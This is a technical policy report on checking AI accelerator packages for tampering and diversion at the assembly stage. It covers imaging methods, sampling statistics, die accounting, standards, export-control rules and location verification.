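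Power noise is probably easier to avoid than to correct. An accelerator's power draw changes abruptly when a workload starts or stops, which disturbs the voltage the sensors depend on. The trusted die could measure at boot, before the compute circuits start, or during a scheduled idle period. That would be enough to detect a swapped part, but it would miss a probe attached only while the accelerator was working.

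#### Ageing

Deric and Holcomb also looked for ageing. They held half of the wires at a low voltage and half at a high one between measurements, and warmed the chip from 25 to 50 degrees halfway through. The two groups didn't diverge. But the test lasted only about three hours, so it is weak evidence about an accelerator that runs for years.

In a much harsher test, Cetin and colleagues kept an FPGA at 85 degrees and 20% above its normal voltage for 535 hours. A ring oscillator, a loop of gates whose frequency depends on their speed, slowed by about 2.6%. A time-to-digital converter's reading fell by 44%, from 58.0 delay elements to 32.4. More than three quarters of each change came in the first 100 hours. ChipletQuake uses the same general type of sensor, so a reference taken on a new part could become useless without recalibration.

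The between-die method should tolerate aging better, because it subtracts the delays of two wires that age together. A slowdown of 2.6% would add very roughly 17 picoseconds to each wire's delay. With a threshold of 300 picoseconds, the 144 cells can change by an average of about 2 picoseconds each before the package fails the test. An untampered package would therefore fail only if the slowdowns of the two wires in a typical pair differed by more than about a tenth, and nobody has measured whether they do.

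A maker could take the reference after first running the part hot for a while, when most of the early drift is over. Updating the reference later is riskier. Cetin and colleagues recommend recalibrating only under trusted conditions and within fixed bounds, so that an attacker can't gradually move the accepted range. The bounds should apply to the total change since the original reference, because many small updates could add up to a large change. Each update also repeats the enrolment problem, since whatever is in the package then becomes part of the new reference.

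## Inspecting packages and accounting for dies

An inspector has to examine a package from outside to find out whether the packaging house built it correctly. An auditor can also check whether the dies that entered the packaging house match those that left. Imaging can reveal extra or wrong parts in the packages an inspector receives, but only die accounting can reveal packages the inspector never receives.

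### X-ray imaging and computed tomography

An X-ray image records how much radiation passes through each part of a package. Solder and copper absorb far more than silicon, so the bumps stand out and the dies look faint. Computed tomography (CT) combines X-ray images taken from many angles into a 3D picture that an inspector can slice in any direction.

Counting dies this way should be fairly easy, because dies are millimetres across and a working die normally sits on a dense array of microbumps. A full array under a supposedly blank filler die would be suspicious, but some designs may use dummy bumps for support, so the inspector needs the designer's bump map.

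Checking the interposer's wires is much harder. Yahyaei, Khan and colleagues (2026), in *Design Guidelines for In-line X-ray Inspection in Advanced Packaging Technology*, scanned an NVIDIA P100, an early accelerator built with CoWoS. Even at a resolution of 0.7 micrometres, the scan didn't adequately resolve the interposer's wiring layers. Their rule of thumb is that a feature should be two to three times as large as the resolution, here 1.4 to 2.1 micrometres, before an inspector can look for defects in it. The large solder bumps under the interposer also distort the image around them.

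Much finer X-ray imaging exists, but not for whole packages. Fonseca, Levine and colleagues at NIST, the US standards institute, imaged wires 160 nanometres wide at a resolution of 75 to 80 nanometres (*Using a 4-megapixel hybrid photon counting detector*, 2026). They first had to thin the chip to about 12 micrometres of silicon and circuitry. Imaging a region of about 1,200 cubic micrometres took just over 10 hours, though they estimate two hours would have been enough. Even at two hours per region, one machine would need roughly 500 years to image a similar circuit layer across the largest die a lithography scanner can print.

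Synchrotrons, particle accelerators that produce very bright X-rays, can resolve finer detail. The instrument in *LamNI* resolved about 19 nanometres in a chip made on a 16-nanometre process, but the imaged region was only about 50 micrometres wide.

Ordinary CT is also slow at fine resolution. *Recent Progress in Structural Integrity Evaluation of Microelectronic Packaging*, a review (Meshki Zadeh, Brand and Dehghan-Niri, 2025), cites a scan of solder bumps that took about 30 minutes to cover an area 2.8 millimetres in diameter. Covering the two compute dies of an NVIDIA Rubin package at that rate would take about 270 scans, or more than five days.

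Factories need faster scans, which have lower resolution. Yahyaei and colleagues simulated an in-line (production-line) system with a resolution of about 7 micrometres. The resolution is limited because the X-ray source is a small spot instead of a perfect point, and a large package has to stay well away from it to have room to rotate. With a spot *s* = 10 micrometres wide, the package 15 centimetres from it and the detector 35 centimetres further on, the magnification is *M* = 50/15 ≈ 3.3. The spot then blurs the image by *s*(1 − 1/*M*) = 7 micrometres. This is fine enough to count dies and see bump arrays, but far too coarse to see interposer wires.

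Meshki Zadeh and colleagues warn that powerful X-ray beams and long scans can damage advanced packages. *Quantum Diamond Microscopy for Non-Destructive Failure Analysis* (2025), a study of faulty phone processors, classes CT as destructive for this reason and leaves it until last. A quick flat image for counting dies needs much less exposure than a fine CT scan. Before scanning packages that will go into service, an assurer should get a dose limit from the designer and the memory maker.

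### Acoustic microscopy

A scanning acoustic microscope sends ultrasound through water into the package and records the echoes from each boundary between materials. Even thin gaps reflect most of the sound, so the microscope is good at finding layers that have separated, and it might show damage left by someone who removed and replaced a die.

In *Wafer-Based Evaluation of the Effects of Center Frequency and F-Number*, Son, Kim and colleagues (2026) measured a modest lateral resolution of 77.4 micrometres with a 50-megahertz ultrasound transducer. They could still see cavities only 150 nanometres deep between two bonded wafers, provided the cavities were wide enough. Scanning an area of 20 by 20 millimetres, with a point recorded every 20 micrometres, took about 48 minutes. The two Rubin compute dies would take more than three hours at that rate, but someone who only wants to count dies could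 use much larger steps.

An assurer should ask for a measured resolution instead of the transducer's frequency, because resolution also depends on how tightly the transducer is focused. The theoretical resolution is δ = 1.02 · *N* · λ, where λ is the wavelength and *N* is the focal length divided by the transducer's width. In tests by Son and colleagues, a 25-megahertz transducer resolved 347 micrometres, while a more tightly focused 20-megahertz one resolved 203 micrometres.

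Higher frequencies give a sharper image, but the sound doesn't travel as far. Meshki Zadeh and colleagues report a resolution of 10 to 15 micrometres at 300 megahertz and about 1 micrometre at 1.12 gigahertz. The gigahertz lens had a focal length of 80 micrometres, while the die in the CoWoS model used by Yahyaei and colleagues is 700 micrometres thick. To image the joints under such a die, a lab would have to grind most of it away. Imaging at lower frequencies normally leaves the part intact, but the part has to go into water, which rules out some moisture-sensitive products.

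### Infrared imaging

Silicon is opaque to visible light but transparent at infrared wavelengths of about 1,000 to 1,100 nanometres. *Infra-Red, In-Situ (IRIS) Inspection of Silicon* (Huang, 2023) describes using this property to photograph circuits through the backs of chips already soldered to circuit boards. The light passes through the bare silicon and reflects off the lowest metal layers. The method needs only a modified consumer camera and does not destroy the chip.

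Each pixel in the sharpest images covered about 1.1 micrometres, near the limit for this light. These images show memory arrays, input/output circuits and other large blocks, but not individual logic gates. Huang later automated the system, and according to *Andrew "bunnie" Huang's IRIS Robot Peers Behind Silicon Chips*, it now images whole chips in minutes.

Infrared imaging is probably the best quick way to tell what type of die is in each position. A compute die of another design would have a different floorplan, and a working die disguised as a blank would show circuits where there should be none. But imaging can't distinguish a genuine die of a lower grade from a better one, or a root-of-trust chiplet enrolled for another product from the correct one.

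The back of the die has to be exposed, so a metal lid or a bonded protection die blocks the view. In AMD's MI455X, an inspector could photograph the accelerator dies but not the fabric dies underneath them. In a memory stack, only the top die would be visible. Thick dies are also harder to see through. Huang estimates that 0.3 millimetres of silicon passes about 10% of the light at 1,000 nanometres. At the same rate of absorption, a die 0.7 millimetres thick would pass about 0.5%, so the inspector would need a longer wavelength or a longer exposure.

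Huang argues that infrared images and electrical self-tests work better together. A hardware Trojan would need extra circuits to fake correct self-test answers, and if the test is complicated enough, those circuits become large enough to see. This is plausible for a small security chiplet on an older process, but a leading-edge compute die has much smaller gates, so a Trojan could fit a lot more logic into the same visible area. Huang notes that neither infrared nor most other imaging would find Trojans that change only the doping of existing transistors.

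### Cutting the package open

Destructive inspection gives the most detail. In cross-sectioning, a lab cuts through the package and polishes the exposed face, which shows the stacked layers along one plane. An electron microscope can then resolve features down to individual transistors. To see a whole circuit, the lab has to remove the die's layers one at a time and image each. Fonseca and colleagues mention a related method that uses an ion beam to mill through a small region, destroying it.

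An earlier survey by Huang illustrates why opening packages is worthwhile. He dissolved the casings of memory cards that all carried the same brand and capacity, and found that the chips inside varied widely. He suspected that some cards came from unrecorded production runs.

A single cut can easily miss a change elsewhere in the package. Foundries want failure-analysis results in about a day, according to Fonseca and colleagues, but the analysis usually starts with a known fault in a known place. An inspector looking for an unknown change would have to search the whole interposer and every die, which would take far longer.

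The table gives the likely result of each method for the changes a packaging house or its partners might make. It assumes that the inspector has the designer's drawings.

| Change | X-ray or CT | Acoustic | Infrared | Destructive |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Extra die beside the others | Found | Probably found | Found if its back is exposed | Found if the lab examines that area |
| Working die in place of a blank | Probably found, from its bumps | Uncertain | Found if its back is exposed | Found if the lab examines it |
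| Compute die of another design | Found if the bumps differ | Probably missed | Found | Found |
| Genuine die of a lower grade | Missed | Missed | Missed | Missed |
| Memory stack of another make | Possibly found, from its internal connections | Uncertain | Possibly found, from the top die | Found |
| Altered interposer wire | Missed unless the wire is large | Missed | Missed | Found only by layer-by-layer imaging |
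| Small Trojan in a compute die | Missed | Missed | Missed | Possibly found, with great effort |

*Out-of-Band Power Side-Channel Detection for Semiconductor Supply Chain Integrity at Scale* (2026) describes how inspectors overlay images on the intended layout to find added wiring or unexpected structures. Without the layout, they can only compare packages with each other, and would miss a change made to all of them. Designers may be reluctant to share their layouts. Huang complains in bunniestudios' *IRIS (Infra-Red, in situ) Project Updates* that makers of security chips don't support any inspection by users. Instead of the full layout, a designer could release a limited reference, such as the outline, bump pattern and infrared image of each die.

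### How many packages to inspect

Few buyers can afford to inspect every package closely, and nobody can use a package after cutting it open. The number of samples depends on how many packages are altered and how reliably the inspection detects the alteration. If a fraction *p* of packages is altered and an inspection catches an altered one with probability *s*, the chance of finding nothing in *n* random samples is

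(1 − *ps*)ⁿ.

To have at least a 95% chance of finding one, the inspector needs *n* ≥ ln(0.05) / ln(1 − *ps*).

| Share of packages altered | Chance of catching an altered package | Samples needed |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 100% | 299 |
| 1% | 80% | 373 |
| 0.1% | 100% | 2,995 |
| 0.1% | 80% | 3,744 |

For large production runs, the number of samples needed barely depends on the size of the run. About 300 are enough for 10,000 packages or for a million. A manufacturer could conceivably destroy 299 accelerators out of a million, although it would be expensive, but not 299 out of 1,000.

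Random sampling therefore works well against a packaging house that alters many packages, such as one that routinely fits cheaper parts, but badly against a targeted attack. If a batch of 10,000 contains one altered package, an inspector would have to examine 9,500 to have a 95% chance of finding it. A buyer who fears such an attack needs a check that runs on every package, such as one that uses die keys and a signed manifest.

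Using the 80% sensitivity figure also means assuming that each altered package has the same independent chance of being caught. If the inspection can't detect a particular change, *s* is zero for that change and inspecting more samples doesn't help. For example, an infrared inspector could look at a million packages without finding any lower-grade dies. A buyer should ask for the sensitivity to each kind of change, ideally from a test in which someone secretly mixes altered packages with good ones.

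False alarms can outnumber true ones when few packages are altered. Suppose 1% of packages are altered, and the inspection catches 80% of them but wrongly flags 1% of good packages. In 373 samples, an inspector should expect about three true alarms and four false ones. Inspectors can screen packages with a cheap method first, then reserve destructive inspection for the packages it flags and a few that it passes.

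### Who should draw the samples

None of this arithmetic applies if the packaging house chooses the samples, because it can send only good packages. The same problem arises if the house learns in advance which serial numbers or production days the inspector will pick.

*Research Directions for Verifiable Crypto-Physically Secure TEEs* (2024) points out that destructive inspection would need a "cut-and-choose" protocol, in which one party commits to a batch before the other chooses what to open. For accelerators, it could work like this:

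1. The packaging house finishes a batch, seals the packages and gives the designer or auditor a complete list of serial numbers.
2. The auditor draws random numbers that the house couldn't have predicted and uses them to select packages from the list.
3. The auditor collects those packages directly and takes them to an independent lab.
4. The house ships the rest only after the lab has reported.

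A package that the packaging house can't produce should count as a failed inspection. Otherwise the house could claim to have lost or scrapped any package that would fail.

Packages also need protection on the way to and from the lab. Huang warns about couriers swapping parts in transit and, more generally, about the gap between checking a part and using it. If the package has a die key, the lab should check the key on arrival and again after any non-destructive inspection.

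A random sample can include only packages on the list. A packaging house that builds accelerators in secret would leave them off the list, and the inspector would find nothing wrong with the listed packages.

### Counting the dies

Die accounting treats the packaging house a little like a bank vault, where everything that goes in has to come out or still be there. For each type of die,

received = delivered in packages + scrapped + still in stock.

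The count should start with the wafer map, a file that records the test result for every die position on a wafer. The foundry sends it to both the designer and the packaging house, so the packaging house can't change the number of good dies on its own. The packaging house's machines record each die's original wafer position and the package it went into. The designer can compare these records with the die identities it reads from finished packages. The same records list memory stacks by serial number.

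Suppose a packaging house receives 20,400 compute dies and delivers 10,000 packages with two dies each. It has no stock left and reports the remaining 400 dies as lost, but the true loss was only 1%.

| Compute dies | Packaging house's report | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Received | 20,400 | 20,400 |
| In delivered packages | 20,000 | 20,000 |
| Lost or broken | 400 | 204 |
| Missing | 0 | 196 |

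The report's totals add up even though 196 good dies are missing, enough for 98 accelerators. The totals alone can't reveal this because the packaging house supplies the figure for losses.

#### Checking the reported losses

An auditor can compare the reported loss with the normal rate. If dies failed independently with a probability of 1%, the house should lose about 204, with a standard deviation of 14. A reported loss of 400 would be almost 14 standard deviations too high. In practice, losses vary from batch to batch much more than this, especially on a new product, and the auditor may not know the normal rate. A house that inflated its losses by only 20 dies would be very hard to catch statistically.

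Physical scrap is better evidence. Of the 400 dies in the report, 196 aren't really scrap, so the house can't produce them. If an auditor picks five of the 400 at random and asks to see them, the chance that all five are real scrap is about 3%, so the audit has about a 97% chance of exposing the fraud. An inspector has to open hundreds of packages to find a 1% alteration rate, whereas five requests are enough here because almost half of the reported scrap is false.

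This works only if the packaging house can't pass off other silicon as the missing dies. If the foundry ships whole wafers for dicing, the house also receives the dies that failed wafer test, and it could present one of those as a good die that broke during assembly. The designer should therefore ask for the failed dies back too and count them separately. A broken die often can't respond to a key challenge, so it helps if the foundry marks each die's wafer position on its back before dicing.

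The house should return scrap to the designer or destroy it in front of a witness. Its own certificate of destruction adds very little assurance. Packages reported as final-test failures deserve the most attention, because they might work.

#### Cross-checking with memory

The missing compute dies aren't much use without memory. If each accelerator needs eight memory stacks, 98 accelerators need 784, along with 98 interposers and 98 substrates. The packaging house would have to explain the loss of these parts too. An auditor should reconcile every type of part and check whether the losses are consistent with each other. For example, a failed package of this kind uses up two compute dies and eight memory stacks, but a die dropped before attachment uses up no memory.

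Memory counts are most useful when one foundry both makes and packages the compute dies. The foundry could start extra wafers and leave them out of its records, and a count that began with its wafer maps would miss them. The memory comes from another company, whose shipping records the foundry doesn't control. Memory makers' sales therefore put an independent limit on how many accelerators the foundry could have built, provided that no one supplies it with unrecorded memory stacks.

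#### Sealed transfers

Dies can also disappear while being shipped between companies. The sender can pack wafers or stacks in a container with a numbered tamper-evident seal and send the seal number and a list of the contents directly to the designer. The receiver then checks the seal, counts the parts and reports any difference before using them. Both companies would have to falsify their records to hide a theft in transit.

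A seal no longer protects the contents once the receiver opens the container. Inside the packaging house, the equivalent is a locked store where two people from different departments, or preferably different employers, sign for each movement of dies and scrap.

### Standards and official guidance

SEMI, the industry association that sets standards for chip factories, already has formats for much of this record-keeping. Its E142 standard covers maps of wafers and other carriers, including the transfer of a device from a position on one carrier to a position on another. Its T23 standard covers tracing single devices through the supply chain. An assurer can reasonably ask a packaging house for records in these formats. The formats make it easier to check the records against those of other companies, but they don't stop anyone from entering false data.

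NIST's draft report IR 8536 proposes a framework for connecting traceability records between companies so that a buyer can follow a product back through its suppliers. Another report, IR 8532, summarises a workshop on semiconductor security that, according to NIST, discussed priorities for standards and guidance. Neither report requires accelerator makers to account for their dies.

The newest guidance comes from the US National Security Agency (NSA), whose *DoD Microelectronics Guidance* lists two reports on custom chips dated 25 August 2026. One catalogues threats, and the other gives best practices for Level of Assurance 1, the lowest of three levels. A program chooses its level based on how critical the chip is to the system and how much national harm would follow if the system failed or someone subverted it. The NSA has published best practices for FPGAs at all three levels, but so far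 only at the first level for custom chips.

Design & Reuse's *Beyond Trusted*, a repost of a Rambus article, describes the new reports in more detail. The reports' threat model includes test, dicing, packaging and delivery. US defence programs must use accredited suppliers unless they request a waiver, and the guidance recommends additional validation unless accredited suppliers do all the development and manufacturing. Rambus benefits from this advice, but it fits accelerators well because the designer, foundry, memory maker and packaging house are unlikely to all be accredited.

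Other governments are looking at the same problem. Cyberagentur's *OevIT Vorstudien Los 4 Lieferketten* (2026), a German study of supply chains, models attacks during assembly separately from attacks at the foundry. Vashistha and colleagues noted in 2022 that the industry had no universal standard for validating chiplets and no independent body to do it. Traceability standards only partly fill that gap, because a complete record of where a chiplet has been doesn't establish what is inside it.

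### What audits and domestic packaging add

A site audit gives the assurer access to evidence that never leaves the packaging house. Auditors can compare the official production report with logs from the die-placement machines, ovens, testers and scrap store. A secret run of 98 accelerators would leave traces in several of these logs. To hide it, the house would have to alter all the logs consistently, which would probably require help from several departments.

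Auditors should be able to arrive unannounced and choose which records and scrap to examine, because a scheduled tour mostly shows that the packaging house can follow its procedures that day. Auditors can't watch every shift or tell by eye whether a die is the right one, but they can take their own samples for imaging, count the stock, and set up cameras or seals that remain after they leave.

The cost of accounting for dies is easier to justify for accelerators than for most chips. Scott Best of Rambus told Semiconductor Engineering that most commercial vendors would reluctantly accept an extra 10 cents for anti-counterfeiting on a $5 chip, while others bargain for less. A similar 2% on an accelerator that sells for tens of thousands of dollars would provide hundreds of dollars per unit for counting dies.

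Domestic packaging makes audits easier to enforce. *US Microelectronics Packaging Ecosystem* (2023) notes that most outsourced assembly and test facilities are outside the United States, and argues for more domestic packaging capacity. A government can vet a domestic plant's staff, prosecute people who falsify records, and inspect the plant without another country's permission. Amkor's planned plant in Arizona would give US authorities this access to packaging for TSMC's customers.

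Inspectors cannot tell what is inside a package from where it was assembled. A domestic plant can still have dishonest employees, and it may receive dies and memory stacks from several other countries. Moving only the packaging also adds an international shipment, which increases the risk of theft and requires another count at the handover. A government that relies on domestic packaging should still reconcile die counts and open a random sample of the packages.

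## How much checking each use of chip identity needs

Imaging, die accounting and checks between dies all cost money, and most uses of chip identity don't need all of them. A regulator who counts accelerators can accept a memory stack of the wrong make. A company that sends secret model weights to an accelerator has little reason to care whether the packaging house built a few extra accelerators. The table gives a judgement of how much checking each of four uses needs.

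| Use | Changes at assembly that would defeat it | Checks that should be enough |
|---|---|---|
| Registry that counts accelerators | Unreported packages, or a root-of-trust chiplet enrolled for another model | Die accounting with returned scrap, plus a signed manifest |
| Check of where a chip is | A copied key, a signing chiplet separated from its compute dies, or an unreported package | Keys generated inside the compute dies, a manifest and die accounting |
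| Signed report of a workload | A malicious memory stack or compute die, an added die, or an imitation root of trust | Keys in every logic die, memory integrity protection and independent inspection of random samples, but the verifier still has to trust the foundry |
| Confidentiality of model weights | A copied key, an imitation root of trust, or a malicious die with a way to send data out | Keys generated inside the die and fast revocation, plus encrypted memory if the packaging house is a suspect |

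### Counting accelerators

A registry should show how many accelerators exist, of which models, and who holds them. The biggest threat to its accuracy is unreported packages, because die keys identify only the parts that someone presents.

US export rules give a rough idea of how accurate a count has to be. *Nvidia Now Demands Customer Lists From Neoclouds Before Handing Over GPUs* (Faisal, 2026) reports that an overseas data centre now needs a US licence to supply more than 12 million points of processing performance to companies headquartered in China. The export rules' usual formula gives an H100 about 15,800 points, so the limit is roughly 760 H100s. Understating the yield by one percentage point on 100,000 packages would hide 1,000 packages, which is more than that limit, so the registry needs someone to check the scrap.

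The Chip Security Act, a US bill, would create something like a partial registry for exported accelerators. *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act* (Rehman, 2026) quotes the version that a House committee passed in March 2026, which would require a "chip security mechanism" on covered chips sent abroad. One permitted mechanism is "periodic on-site audits or inventories" at the approved destination. Rehman, who has no legal training, makes the fair practical objection that an owner who knows when the auditors are coming can move chips before they arrive.

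A destination inventory also starts too late to catch a dishonest packaging house. The auditor compares the chips in the building with the exporter's list, and an accelerator that left the plant unrecorded won't be on it.

The Chip Security Act was not yet law on 9 December 2026. Its sponsors introduced it in May 2025, and the House Foreign Affairs Committee approved it by voice vote on 26 March 2026 (Bloomberg Government, *Chip Security Bill Advances in House After Super Micro Case*, 2026). In July, *Chips bills poised for NDAA ride* (2026) reported that it would probably join the Senate's version of the annual defence bill. The final House version is dated 8 December (US House of Representatives, *Michael D. Rogers National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2027*, 2026). The Business Times' *New export controls put on fast track after Jensen Huang hearing* (2026) states that this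 version includes the Chip Security Act and that Congress is on track to pass it within days.

If the March wording survives, the Commerce Department will have a year from enactment to impose the requirement, using techniques feasible on the day of enactment. A signed manifest of a package's dies would probably not meet that test, since no public description of a current accelerator mentions one. The first required checks would therefore have to use the keys that accelerators already have.

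### Checking where an accelerator is

The bill's toughest option is a ping, in which a chip answers a signal in a way that reveals its location. One method is to time the answer. Signals in optical fibre travel about 200 kilometres per millisecond, so if an answer takes *t* milliseconds to come back, the chip is at most

*d* = 100*t* kilometres

from the server that asked. An owner can delay the answer and make the chip seem further away, but can't make it seem nearer.

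CSET's *Tracking AI Chips*, a September 2026 report from a Georgetown University policy group, assesses whether such methods are viable and worth their cost. Voltgrid News' *NVIDIA Location Verification for Non-US Neoclouds; Tool Covers 100K GPUs* (2026) reports CSET's estimate that they are accurate to about 20 miles at best. That distance corresponds to a third of a millisecond. Signing an answer can take longer than that, so the verifier has to know the signing time closely or let the die do the slow part before timing starts. A 20-mile error matters little for telling Malaysia from China, but a verifier could confuse southern Malaysia with Singapore.

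On 30 November 2026, NVIDIA announced that neoclouds (companies that mainly rent out AI accelerators) outside the United States must use its free Fleet Intelligence software (Martin, 2026, *Nvidia To Use Fleet Intelligence Tool To Combat GPU Smuggling*). The software uses server telemetry and communication delays to judge whether chips are at authorised locations, and it covers more than 100,000 GPUs (EconoTimes, 2026, *Nvidia Requires Emerging Overseas Cloud Providers to Track GPU Locations*). NVIDIA has given no start date for the requirement (Voltgrid News). It is also appointing a compliance chief who will report to both its chief executive and its board (Stanciuc, 2026, *Nvidia export compliance push aims to ‘protect American technology’*).

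Morgan Stanley forecasts that NVIDIA will need 780,000 CoWoS wafers in 2026. Even at only ten packages per wafer, that would be 7.8 million packages, so the hundred thousand GPUs the tool covers so far are a little over 1% of one year's output.

People disagree about whether chipmakers can do more. In March, the Semiconductor Industry Association, whose members include NVIDIA, called the bill's tracking mandates "new, untested, and potentially infeasible." But Representative Bill Foster, a cosponsor, told MIT Technology Review that NVIDIA's representatives had privately said they could implement them (Newsroom America, *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts*, 2026). Foster has nothing in writing, and NVIDIA didn't respond to requests for comment. NVIDIA's November announcement makes his account more believable, at least for software.

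A timing check shows only that a device with the right key is near the server. If the person operating a packaging house's tester kept a copy of a die's key, a cheap device could use it to answer from the approved building while the accelerator worked somewhere else. If the key is in a separate signing chiplet, the house could put that chiplet in a decoy package, provided the compute dies will start without it. Keys that each compute die generates for itself prevent both attacks. Wrong memory, a slower compute die or altered wiring would not affect the location check, so an assurer who needs only location can skip imaging.

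An assurer should ask whether Fleet Intelligence gets a signed response from the GPU. If the software takes the GPU's identity from the server's records instead, the server's owner can falsify it without tampering with a package.

### Reporting what workload ran

Of the uses of chip identity, a signed workload report requires by far the most checking of the package. An H100's attestation covers its firmware and configuration, not the customer's program. Trusted software, typically running in a protected virtual machine on the CPU, has to measure the program to identify it. Even then, the report is true only if the accelerator executes what the software loaded.

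A malicious memory stack could break that link by returning different instructions after the measurement. It could also spoil the results. *AI's hidden attack surface* (Osborne, 2026) describes a University of Toronto experiment in which flipping one bit in GPU memory cut a model's accuracy from 80% to 0.1%. The researchers attacked genuine memory, but a malicious stack could flip any bit if the compute die didn't check the data.

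The accelerator's owner may want the false report. A cloud customer's secrets are at risk from a thief or the cloud operator, but a government that has promised not to train large models might itself cheat, and it would have money, time and possibly influence over a packaging house. That threat justifies memory integrity checks, keys in every logic die and destructive inspection of samples that an outsider picks. None of these measures would reliably find a small Trojan in a compute die.

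US law doesn't yet depend on signed workload reports, although one provision could use them. In November 2026 the Bureau of Industry and Security, the Commerce Department's export-control agency, issued *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), an interim rule on overseas data centres that supply large amounts of computing to companies from China and other arms-embargoed countries. The licence requirement exempts commercial recommender systems, such as those that online shops use, so a data centre that claims the exemption is making a statement about its workload. Under the rule, data centres must investigate their customers and who owns them, which produces paperwork. A signed report would be better evidence, but making a training run look like a recommender system in the paperwork is far easier than making a malicious memory stack.

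### Keeping model weights secret

To protect its model, a company releases the weights only to an accelerator that passes attestation. The most dangerous weakness is a copied key, which lets a thief imitate a genuine accelerator in software and receive the weights. One key may be enough to steal the whole model, whereas falsifying a registry takes hundreds of accelerators. The designer should therefore have each die generate its own key, and the company should check for revoked certificates each time before releasing the weights. NVIDIA runs an online service for this check.

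A malicious memory stack could read unencrypted weights but could not send them out of the package by itself. An attacker who controls the customer's software could use that software to send them out, but could probably steal the weights without a malicious memory stack. For most companies, the sealed package is a sensible trust boundary. A company that expects a foreign intelligence service to try to steal its weights should ask for encrypted memory and authentication between dies.

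A package of genuine dies protects model weights equally well whether or not it was reported. Die accounting therefore adds almost nothing to weight protection, although it is essential for a registry.

### What the recorded cases involve

The cases that moved Congress to act concern finished products. In March 2026 US prosecutors indicted a co-founder of the server maker Super Micro Computer for allegedly diverting NVIDIA processors to Chinese buyers, Bloomberg Government reports. *Bill that would mandate AI chip location tracking gains industry support*, a news story from June, reports that three people were charged in a March case involving $2.5 billion of AI chips, which may well be the same case. Prosecutors are also investigating whether Megaspeed, a Singapore-based NVIDIA customer, took part in smuggling. The company denies wrongdoing, according to The Business Times. *US Congress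 Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China* (Faisal, 2026) reports that NVIDIA's chief executive, Jensen Huang, acknowledged to senators in December that people are smuggling computers with NVIDIA chips into China.

There is also a public case of diverted dies. In 2024 the analysis firm TechInsights took apart a Huawei accelerator and found a compute die made by TSMC, which US rules barred from making such dies for Huawei. TSMC stopped shipping to Sophgo, a Chinese chip designer whose order matched the die. Sophgo denied having any business with Huawei. The die was genuine, and the alleged deception was about who had ordered it.

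None of these cases involves a die swapped during 2.5D assembly. Osborne warns that counterfeit chips are entering global distribution channels. That is a reason to check parts on arrival, but it is not evidence of tampering inside a package. The mismatched memory cards that hardware researcher Huang opened are a closer parallel.

This record is only modest evidence that packaging houses are honest. Investigators can trace a smuggled server through shipping papers, payments and witnesses, but after a well-chosen die swap the part still works and its signature still verifies, and buyers rarely open accelerators to check the dies. Investigators would probably find many smuggling cases before their first die swap even if swaps were fairly common.

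### Why a cheat would probably choose another route

Economics is better evidence than the case record. Someone who wants banned computing power has several options that don't involve a packaging house.

| Route | What it takes | What now stands in the way |
|---|---|---|
| Reship finished servers | A buyer in a permitted country | New licence requirements, and location checks once they are in force |
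| Rent remote access | An account with an overseas data centre | The November 2026 rule, for large amounts of computing |
| Order dies through another company | A chip design and a front company | Checks by foundries and packaging houses on who designed the chip |
| Keep packages reported as scrap | A dishonest packaging house | Very little, unless the designer demands the scrap |
| Build parts with false identities | A dishonest packaging house, and often a foundry or a stolen key | Die keys, and a manifest if the designer signs one |

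Reshipping needs no technical skill. ASF and GeoComply's *Leveraging Existing Location Verification Technology to Adapt Export Controls* describes the usual method, in which smugglers claim chips are going to a permitted country, often in Southeast Asia, and then send them on to China. GeoComply sells location tracking and would benefit if Congress required it, but the criminal cases fit this description.

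The difference in scale is large. At an assumed $50,000 per accelerator, including its share of the server, $2.5 billion buys 50,000 accelerators. To divert that many through false scrap reports, a packaging house that starts 100,000 packages would have to write off half of them, which any customer would notice.

Remote access was easier still, because the chips never had to cross a border. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026) says the new rule should stop companies from using data centres in third countries to get around the shipping limits. Data centres already above the limit have until 17 February 2027 to comply. The rule also requires licences for advanced chips sent to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, where the bureau considers the risk of diversion unusually high, but companies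 with US headquarters are exempt if they meet reporting requirements. NVIDIA is also tightening its own rules. Faisal relays a report in The Information that neoclouds must now hand over customer lists before receiving any GPUs.

As these routes close, the packaging route will become more attractive. An accelerator the packaging house reported as scrap has no export record, no customer and no entry in a tracking tool, so none of the new measures applies to it. Die accounting should therefore come before exotic defences and be working by the time location checks become mandatory.

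The November rule applies to packaging companies, but it concerns their customers. US rules presume that an advanced logic chip belongs to the controlled class of AI chips unless the companies handling it can show otherwise. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) explains that foundries and outside packaging companies now have fewer ways to overcome this presumption for designers that the US government hasn't approved or authorised. Under the original 2025 version, an approved packaging company could overcome it by confirming that the finished package had fewer than 30 billion transistors, so regulators have already relied on packaging companies to confirm what a package contains.

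### The dispute over trusting the package

Many engineers think it is reasonable to stop checking at the package. NVIDIA took this position when it left the H100's memory unencrypted. The few companies that can assemble a leading accelerator depend on a handful of very large customers, and a proven case of tampering could end those relationships. Attackers also have cheaper options, so money spent on checking every die might do more good in customs enforcement.

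Other researchers argue that no die should trust its neighbours. Williams and colleagues write that security features such as Intel's SGX are usually built into silicon that may itself be untrustworthy, and don't protect anything outside their own processor. They add that traditional defences for on-chip networks rely on a single trusted company to build both the network and its security features. That condition fails once a designer buys chiplets from several vendors. People who hold this view also expect governments to take an interest as accelerators become more important to national power. Designs take years to reach production, so a designer who waits for the first proven attack before adding defences won't be able to ship them for years.

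The two sides disagree less about engineering than about a few facts.

Whether the package can be trusted depends partly on who makes the dies. Williams and colleagues concede that nearly all chiplets today have one designer and one manufacturer, which favours trusting the package for now. A commercial accelerator with a compute or I/O die from an unfamiliar vendor would weaken the case for trust considerably.

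They also differ on how likely a cheat is to get caught. If a packaging house gains *G* by cheating, loses *L* when caught, and gets caught with probability *p*, then cheating pays when *G* > *pL*. Suppose it diverts 1,000 accelerators worth $40,000 each and would lose $1 billion in future profit if caught. Cheating then pays only if *p* is below 4%. An auditor who inspects scrap can easily keep *p* above that, but *p* could easily be lower at a house that nobody audits. The argument from reputation therefore supports trusting the packaging house only if someone at least occasionally checks its work.

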